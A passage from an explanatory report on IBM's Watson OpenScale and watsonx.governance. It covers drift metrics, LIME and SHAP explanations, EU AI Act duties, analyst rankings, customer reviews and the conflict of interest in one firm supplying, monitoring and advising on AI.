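This means that 20% of the applications would have to change purpose to restore the old mix. The overlap coefficient adds up the smaller share in each row:

Σ min(p, b) = 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.80

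IBM subtracts the overlap from 1 to get a drift score, which here is 0.20. This score always equals the total variation distance when both sets of shares add up to 1. Output drift uses only these two measures, so the second adds no information to the first.

Jensen-Shannon distance compares each set of shares with the average:

√[½ × Σ b log₂(b ÷ m) + ½ × Σ p log₂(p ÷ m)]

The first sum is about 0.044 and the second about 0.042. Their average is 0.043, and its square root is about 0.21. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 would give about 0.17, so anyone who copies a threshold from another tool should check which base that tool uses.

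The third measure, Jensen-Shannon distance, adds information because it gives more weight to values that were rare or absent in training. Suppose every loan in the training data was for a car, and 20% of new applications are for home repairs. Total variation distance is again 0.20, but Jensen-Shannon distance is about 0.33. Jensen-Shannon distance also stays finite when a new category appears, unlike the population stability index (PSI), which lenders often use. According to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025), this stability comes with less sensitivity to shifts.

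For a continuous input such as income, the software estimates a smooth curve for each data set and compares the two curves at evenly spaced points. All these scores run from 0 to 1, and the bank sets a threshold for each. None of them shows whether a change is harmful. If the model is equally accurate on car loans and debt loans, the shift in the example is harmless.

### Whether IBM has withdrawn the original monitor

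IBM has very probably withdrawn its original drift monitor, "Drift (Classic)", from current versions. The October 2025 edition of IBM's *What's new and changed in Watson OpenScale* announced that release 5.3 would remove the monitor from the interface and the programming tools, and told customers to switch to drift v2. IBM released version 5.3.0 of the platform that December, according to *What's new and changed in Common core services*. IBM's *Evaluation metrics* lists both generations in its edition for watsonx.governance 2.2, but only drift v2 in an undated cloud edition. Customers on older releases can still run the original.

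The newer version has no direct replacement for the data-consistency rules. Feature drift shows that the mix of incomes has changed, but it doesn't pick out the individual application with an odd combination of values.

### Drift in text

The original monitor handled only structured data, records with fixed fields such as age and income. For language models, watsonx.governance trains an auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. According to IBM's *Embedding drift evaluation metric* (2025), the network processes embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the baseline texts. For the network's output, the software computes cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists and ranges from 0 to 2, and Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between them. It uses the usual spread of these distances to set a cutoff. New texts beyond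 the cutoff are outliers, and the drift score is the percentage of records that are outliers.

*DetAIL* (Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2022), a tool that IBM researchers built with two Indian universities, uses a similar idea to find drift in text. An auto-encoder trained on reviews of insurance companies, for example, should rebuild another insurance review well and a news story badly. The tool also hides one word at a time to identify which words make a text look unfamiliar.

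The researchers trained the tool on film reviews or insurance reviews, then mixed in texts from other collections. The version they chose for deployment separated familiar from unfamiliar texts with at least 94% accuracy in nine of ten pairings, and with 82% accuracy in the tenth, which paired restaurant reviews with insurance reviews. News stories and film reviews are easy to separate, so these tests don't show how well the tool would detect gradual changes in how customers write about the same subject.

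Madaan and colleagues report that they integrated DetAIL into OpenScale and used it to monitor a model that classifies insurance reviews. However, IBM states in its FAQ that OpenScale cannot detect drift in text models. The integration may have been a demonstration that never became a standard feature.

### How much a drift alert is worth

IBM researchers found that drift can occur without making a difference. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) used their own monitoring framework, not OpenScale, to follow three models that forecast retail sales in March 2022. Each model predicted a product's average daily sales at a given location over seven days, so the researchers could check every forecast a week later.

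They measured drift with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Every KS test they reported was highly statistically significant, but the forecasts remained about as accurate as before. Large samples explain much of this. In the smallest data set, with 332,000 records, a distance of 0.0033 was enough for significance. On 20 March the distance for that model's predictions was 0.065, so the share of predictions below any given sales level had changed by at most 6.5 percentage points. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, but it had no visible effect on forecast accuracy.

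The study covered less than a month, and little more than a week for two of the models. Accuracy never fell, so Eck and colleagues could not test whether drift predicts a real decline. But their results show that a significant shift alone is a poor reason to retrain a model.

OpenScale compares distances with thresholds instead of testing for significance, so a tiny shift won't trigger an alert just because the sample is huge. But the bank has to decide how much drift is too much. To do so sensibly, it needs records of past drift and how accuracy changed afterwards, which a lender builds up slowly.

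Small samples cause the opposite problem, false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records that had not drifted. The population stability index (PSI) raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on fewer than two days on average with 200. PSI isn't among the distances IBM lists, but chance variation affects those too. Suppose a bank's applications fall into three categories whose shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. The total variation distance between a sample and that mix will average about 0.08 with 50 applications and about 0.008 with 5,000. The bank therefore needs a large enough minimum sample, as it does for the fairness monitor.

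Checking more often produces more false alarms. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020), also from IBM, calculates that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 98% chance of at least one false alarm over 81 separate batches. The paper recommends a method that looks for a change in the model's confidence scores and raises its threshold over time to keep the false-alarm rate constant. IBM's guide, *Configuring drift v2 evaluations*, describes thresholds that the user sets, with no such adjustment.

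Even a bank with large samples may eventually get constant alerts. In Solozobov's Lending Club data, ordinary changes over the years pushed the combined drift score to its maximum in later periods, because each period was compared with the same early loans. IBM's monitors also use a fixed baseline, the training data, so a model used for years could have the same problem. An alert is best treated as a reason to inspect a sample of cases, and a bank that retrains after every alert will waste a lot of work.

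### Explaining a single decision

The drift monitors describe batches of applications. To explain a single decision, such as the rejection of the $12,000 application from the 23-year-old who earns $31,000, the product offers LIME, SHAP, contrastive explanations and what-if tests. All four use perturbation, which means changing the model's inputs and observing how its output changes. The fairness monitor also uses perturbation when it swaps a person's group.

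LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It finds a simple formula that imitates the model for applicants similar to this one:

1. The software creates many variants of the application with different ages, incomes and loan amounts. It uses statistics from the training data, such as medians and standard deviations, to choose the values.
2. It sends each variant to the bank's model and records the probability of approval.
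3. It gives more weight to the variants that are closest to the real application.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the features, to the model's answers.
5. It reports the features with the largest weights as the main reasons for the decision.

LIME chooses the formula g that minimizes Σ w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², where z is a variant, f(z) is the model's probability of approval, g(z) is the formula's estimate, and w(z) is the variant's weight. The model gave our applicant a 36% chance of approval. LIME's formula might add about 1.5 percentage points to that chance for each extra $1,000 of income and subtract 2 for each extra $1,000 borrowed. The explanation would then list the loan amount and the income as the main reasons for the refusal.

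SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides the gap between this applicant's score and the average score among the features. Suppose the average chance of approval is 60%, this applicant's is 36%, and only income and loan amount matter. Taking the applicant's income into account first lowers the chance from 60% to 50%, and adding the loan amount lowers it to 36%. In the other order, the loan amount lowers it to 54% and income then lowers it to 36%. Income accounts for 10 points in one order and 18 in the other, so SHAP assigns it the average, 14. The loan amount gets the remaining 10 of the 24 points. With more features there are far more orders, so the software usually has to estimate the averages.

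To produce a contrastive explanation, the software looks for a small change that would reverse the decision. It might find that the model would have approved a loan of $8,000. The bank can lock features that an applicant can't change, such as age, so that the software varies only the others. In a what-if test, an employee changes the values by hand and sees the new prediction. IBM supports contrastive explanations and what-if tests only for models that classify structured records. LIME also works with models that predict amounts or classify text or images.

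### The case against LIME and SHAP, and for using them

The main objection to both methods is that they explain one output, but people read the explanation as a description of the whole model. Andrews reports this criticism from World Privacy Forum researchers, who warn that the results can mislead when the model is complex and non-linear. In the loan example, income adds 1.5 points per $1,000 for someone who earns about $31,000. In the same model, extra income might have no effect above $80,000, or a high income might count against an applicant who also has large debts. An auditor could not learn this from our applicant's explanation alone.

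LIME's explanation can be wrong even for applications similar to the one it explains. Its formula predicts that asking for $8,000 instead of $12,000 would raise the chance of approval from 36% to 44%, which is still a refusal. But the contrastive explanation showed that the model would approve the smaller loan. Both results can come from the same model if its chance of approval jumps at some amount between $8,000 and $12,000, because LIME's formula is a weighted sum and cannot reproduce a jump. LIME also picks its variants at random, so two runs may rank the reasons differently.

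It is still reasonable to use these methods, because a refused applicant wants to know about one decision, and a local explanation addresses that. The methods need only the model's outputs, so they work with many types of model, and the World Privacy Forum's researchers say this is why they are popular. The bank can also test an explanation. If LIME attributes a refusal to the loan amount, an employee can enter a smaller amount and see whether the decision changes. This check takes one prediction and would have exposed the error over the $8,000 loan. A bank that wants an exact account of its whole model can use a simpler model, such as a scorecard that adds up points, if it is accurate enough.

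The objection is stronger where the product itself uses SHAP to describe the whole model. When a customer turns on SHAP explanations, the software uses SHAP's overall results to choose the important features to monitor for drift. An overall ranking can give a low rank to a feature that matters a great deal to a few people. For example, length of employment might decide most students' applications but hardly affect anyone else's. If students are 3% of applicants, the software could leave that feature out, and the bank would get no feature-drift alert when students' work histories changed. Staff can prevent this by adding the feature to the list manually.

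## What IBM claimed about compliance, and how observers judged it

IBM has presented the software as an aid to legal compliance since 2018, at first for its audit trail and now for its automated compliance reports. Analysts rank the product highly, though mostly on criteria that have little to do with whether its monitors are accurate.

### From an audit trail to packaged regulations

In its October 2018 announcement, published by insideHPC, IBM said OpenScale's logs could help companies comply with rules such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. AIwire's *IBM Seeks Transparency into AI Decision Making* repeated the claim when the product went on sale that December. The claim was modest and largely fair. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions, and good records help a bank provide it. But the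 logs are also a new store of personal data, so the GDPR applies to them too. The bank needs a lawful reason to keep data on each applicant's income and debts, and has to delete it when that reason no longer applies.

In November 2023, IBM described watsonx.governance as a "nutrition label" for AI. Kareem Yusuf, a senior vice president, said it could "translate regulations into enforceable policies". The label comparison is generous because IBM's customers choose many of their own metrics and thresholds, so two banks' records may not be comparable. Shoppers can compare two cereals because the law fixes what a food label must list.

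Compliance Accelerators followed in June 2025 as a paid add-on. They are libraries of rules that a customer can search for the obligations that apply to it and link to its own AI systems. An employee at the bank might open the entry for consumer lending, select the duty to keep logs, and attach the payload records as evidence. IBM named five sets of rules in the library, which differ a good deal in legal force:

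- The EU AI Act is binding law.
- New York City's Local Law 144 is also binding, but covers only automated tools for hiring and promotion.
- SR 11-7 is guidance on managing models that the Federal Reserve issued to banks in 2011.
- ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and a company can pay an outside body to certify that it follows it.
- The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary.

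Software cannot meet some of these obligations. Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to examine a hiring tool for bias every year. An employer could use IBM's monitor to prepare figures for the audit but would still have to hire the auditor.

IBM's *AI governance software and solutions*, a current marketing page, goes further than the 2025 announcement. It advertises automated compliance work across more than 200 regulatory frameworks and "audit-ready reports". In *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*, Ashoori and Byrd (2026) list plans for "horizon scanning", or watching for new regulation, and for AI agents that help with risk and compliance forms. In September 2026 IBM agreed to build regulatory information from CUBE, a company that tracks financial rules, into the product, according to Global Custodian's *CUBE, IBM partner on AI regulatory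 monitoring*.

Customers have good reason to want this, because deadlines change. The EU has moved its original deadline for credit models by 16 months, so a bank that hasn't updated its records would have the wrong date.

### The EU AI Act's duties and IBM's features

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit assessment and employment, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts its own name on it. If our bank lends in Germany with a loan model it built, the bank is the provider, and it keeps those duties even if it buys IBM's monitor.

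The table lists six of the duties beside the closest IBM features. The first row follows the current text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, and the others follow the original law, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reproduces.

| Duty under the Act | IBM's feature | What people must still decide or prove |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9): identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Inventory of use cases, risk assessments, approval workflows | Which remaining risks are acceptable |
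| Data governance (Article 10): use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias | Factsheets, fairness checks on training data | Whether past borrowers represent future applicants |
| Logging (Article 12): record events automatically | Payload data, history of model versions | What else to log, and how long to keep it |
| Human oversight (Article 14): let people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Alerts, explanations, what-if tests | Who has the training, time and authority to overrule the model |
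| Accuracy (Article 15): reach an appropriate level of accuracy and maintain it | Accuracy metrics where labels exist, drift estimates where they don't | What level is appropriate, and whether borrowers' repayments confirm it |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72): collect and analyze data on performance throughout the system's life | Scheduled monitors, dashboards | What an alert means, and whether the repair worked |

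The software is strongest on logging and on collecting data after release, because both are routine jobs that people do badly by hand. Article 9 requires the provider to use that data to look for risks it had missed, and to keep reviewing the whole process, so a dashboard would not be enough unless someone acted on it.

Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The bank therefore has to choose its fairness limit in advance and be able to defend it. Pointing to the 80% figure in the documentation would be a weak defense on its own.

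Under the same article, the provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, and then add controls for those it can't eliminate. This order matters for IBM's debiasing endpoint, which leaves the biased model in place. If a bank could have retrained the model, a regulator could reasonably ask why it didn't, though the bank might argue that the endpoint is part of the system's design.

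The original Act sets a general minimum of six months for keeping logs, but Solozobov estimated that final outcomes in consumer credit take 12 to 36 months. A bank that deleted its payload data after six months would meet the minimum, but it could never match those predictions with repayments and would lose its best evidence on accuracy.

For credit models, the 2024 text lets the provider assess its own compliance and sign a declaration, so nobody independent has to check the bank's file before the model goes into use. That makes the quality of the evidence more important. A complete file can still contain a poor estimate of accuracy or a fairness test that compares the wrong groups.

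The EU has postponed these duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The National Law Review reports that the regulation moved the date for Annex III uses, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in Annex I products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

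FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Commission also still has to publish guidance for companies on parts of the high-risk rules and on monitoring after sale. Any vendor that sells a finished mapping from the Act to its own features is therefore relying partly on its own interpretation of the law.

### Early praise and the analysts' rankings

The first outside endorsement came from Vinodh Swaminathan of KPMG, who said in IBM's launch announcement that the new features "are designed to enable and enhance trust amongst organizations". This describes an intended effect, and KPMG had an interest in the product's success because its AI in Control framework used OpenScale.

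Philip Howard and Daniel Howard of the analyst firm Bloor Research gave a more favorable assessment in *IBM Watson OpenScale*. They wrote that they knew of no other company offering bias detection and mitigation together with explanation tools. They also praised IBM for connecting data scientists' work to business owners and for its ethical positioning. The brief's published summary compares vendors' offerings but reports no test of the software and names no funder.

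IBM's most prominent endorsement came in June 2026, when the research firm Gartner named it a Leader in its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms. A Magic Quadrant charts vendors by "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision", and Leaders do well on both. Gartner's *FAQ* lists 15 weighted criteria behind the two scores. These include products and services, innovation and product strategy, but also financial viability, pricing, marketing, sales strategy and geographic reach.

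These criteria are useful to a bank choosing a supplier for ten years, since it needs one that will stay in business and can support the software in the bank's country. But the list contains no test of whether the software finds biased models or estimates accuracy correctly. Holistic AI, a competitor of IBM, lists the functions Gartner looks for in this market. These are also mostly administrative: keeping a register of AI systems, managing compliance risk, enforcing policies, scoring risks, collecting evidence and working with other software.

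Gartner also publishes a companion report that scores the products themselves on 13 capabilities. Holistic AI ranked first of 13 vendors for risk and compliance, with 3.90 out of 5. So IBM, though named a Leader, did not have the top-scoring product for the job that its Compliance Accelerators address. Both companies have a reason to publicize the result that favors them.

Gartner is more cautious than the vendors that quote it. According to Holistic AI, Gartner's companion report found that, among more than 100 vendors marketing such software, "few products meet the comprehensive needs" of large companies. Gartner describes its publications as opinion, not fact, and advises buyers to treat a Magic Quadrant as a starting point. It states that being a paying client doesn't affect a vendor's position. IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* (2026) offers the full report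 to readers who fill in a form, so the ranking brings IBM potential customers. Gartner's reports include both strengths and cautions about vendors, but Ashoori and Byrd, who both work for IBM, mention only the favorable result.

The research firm IDC had already named IBM a Leader in 2025. According to IBM, IDC assessed how well each vendor's current products met customers' needs and how well its strategy fit their needs over the next three to five years. This is again a judgment about what to buy, and it does not establish how often the monitors are right.

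Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a November review by the analyst Dion Hinchcliffe, compares 23 offerings. Hinchcliffe worked from public documents and says the result is neither a ranking nor a certification. He warns that frameworks such as NIST's give companies guidance on managing AI but don't establish that any product enforces them. This is a fair caution about the "enforceable policies" of 2023, because linking a rule to a loan model records that the rule applies, but something else has to stop the model when it breaks the rule.

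### What customers report

By June 2026, Gartner's user review site, Peer Insights, had four reviews of watsonx.governance, with scores of 5, 5, 4 and 3. The most detailed review was the least favorable. Its writer, a product manager at a large services company, liked the vision but found the reality "not as out of the box as claimed". The manager said that connecting agents from ServiceNow, SAP and Microsoft was painful and took a lot of manual work, and that getting answers meant going through several IBM teams. A later version of the site, Gartner Peer Insights (2026), marks this review "Partner", so the reviewer's company may have had business ties with IBM.

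G2's *IBM watsonx.governance Reviews* (2026) has a larger sample, with an average rating of 4.3 out of 5 from 88 reviews in November. Users praised the factsheets, and one found the Compliance Accelerators practical because they connected to actual workflows. Several complained about a complicated setup, and one about the manual configuration needed for models on Amazon's SageMaker. Reviewers reported an average of four months to get the software running.

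The complaints on the two sites agree, which makes them more credible. They also qualify IBM's long-standing promise that the product works with anyone's models. It does, but customers may have to do much of the connecting themselves. Otherwise the reviews are weak evidence. The reviewers were self-selected, and one on G2 lists their occupation, in Indonesian, as "unemployed". Most of them judge whether the software is convenient, and a user can give a drift monitor five stars without comparing its estimates with later defaults.

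### Who checks the checker

On the day IBM announced its first bias tools, Davies (2018), in *IBM unveils software to detect AI bias*, asked whether it was sensible to use one algorithm to check another for errors. The checking algorithm might also be faulty or biased, and could compound the problem.

The worry applies to the accuracy estimate and to the detector in IBM's published debiasing method, because both rely on a second trained model, but hardly to the disparate impact ratio, which is simple division. The bank needs to know how often those second models are wrong. It can find out by running the monitor on old loans with the repayment records hidden, then comparing its estimates with whether borrowers repaid.

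At a Fortune conference in Paris in November 2019, someone suggested to Francesca Rossi, the head of AI ethics at IBM Research, that the free AI Fairness 360 toolkit could encourage a "checklist mentality" among its users. Rossi replied, "There is not a moment where you check something and you're done" (Meyer 2019, *IBM*). She said that every design choice can introduce bias, that AI experts can't identify and resolve these problems alone, and that the toolkits were a way for researchers to work out the best approach together.

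This is a good answer for a free research library but a less convincing one for the commercial product, which IBM sells partly on the promise of less work. A compliance officer who buys automated evidence collection and audit-ready reports hopes the job will eventually be done. IBM could reply that its workflows send each system to a named person for approval, and that a checklist is better than relying on memory. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on the approver having enough time and knowledge to reject a system.

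### How well anyone has tested governance tools

Kaye and Dixon (2023) wrote *Risky Analysis* for the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. They compared the methods in a sample of governance tools, mainly from governments and international bodies, with research published between 2017 and 2023. "Tool" here covers questionnaires and written guidance as well as software. Andrews says they examined 18 tools closely, from Australia, Canada, Dubai, Ghana, Singapore, the UK and the US.

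Seven of the 18 tools (more than 38%) mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three methods that Kaye and Dixon consider unsuitable for the way the tools used them: the four-fifths rule, LIME and SHAP. Andrews reports that six tools referred to LIME or SHAP, and three to the four-fifths rule.

The review is relevant to IBM's methods because IBM's software uses LIME and SHAP and its documentation suggests a threshold of 0.8, but the review didn't test watsonx.governance. Andrews also names AI Fairness 360 among the tools that use or refer to the four-fifths rule. The review counts a guide that mentions SHAP in passing the same as software that relies on it, so the 38% measures how widely the methods have spread, not how much harm they have done.

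Kaye and Dixon also found the three methods in at least 12 entries in a catalogue of AI tools kept by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Andrews gives the figure as 15. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, agreed with the concerns and said that her organization can't vet every tool and doesn't endorse those it lists. A listing is therefore not evidence of a tool's quality.

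A larger review, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), examined whether the makers of such tools had tested them. The researchers started with 1,313 papers and narrowed them down to 226 tools, of which only 82 (36%) came with any evidence of validation. The standard was lenient, since a made-up case study or a test of the code counted. But the researchers looked only at each tool's own documentation, so outsiders may have tested some of the other 144.

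Among the 82 validated tools, 27% dealt with monitoring and 10% with the people AI systems affect. The list includes AI Fairness 360 and IBM Watson Studio, IBM's software for building models. Kuehnert and colleagues cite Watson Studio as an example of a real-world pilot, but none of this validates OpenScale's monitors.

Kuehnert and colleagues also point out that a fair model can still lead to unfair decisions. In an earlier study of a child-abuse hotline, workers made different decisions from the same algorithmic output. The bank's loan officers could likewise overrule the model's refusals for men more often than for women. Monitoring the model's predictions won't reveal this unless the bank also logs the final decisions.

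*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) found that evaluations had mostly examined whether people could use the tools, and seldom whether the tools changed how companies build AI or how the resulting systems behaved. A test of OpenScale's effectiveness might compare similar lenders with and without its monitors, and count how many biased models each group found and repaired.

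### One company as supplier, monitor and adviser

IBM sells AI models, the platform for running them, the software that monitors them and a library of the rules those models should meet. It also sells consulting on AI governance, so a customer can buy an AI system, the checks on it and advice on passing them from the same company.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls acting as both auditor and consultant a serious conflict of interest that can erode public trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors keep assurance strictly separate from consulting, avoid depending on one client for much of their revenue, and disclose financial ties. It also proposes cooling-off periods for staff who move between an auditor and a company it audits. These proposals concern audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI, so they apply to IBM's product only by analogy.

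The analogy has limits because selling monitoring software is not the same as auditing. A company that sells accounting software has no duty to be independent of its customers, since an outside accountant can examine their books. The conflict becomes serious when a bank presents IBM's reports to a regulator as an independent opinion, especially if IBM also built the model or advised on the thresholds. The bank can avoid this by giving the payload data and records of later repayments to an auditor with no stake in the sale.
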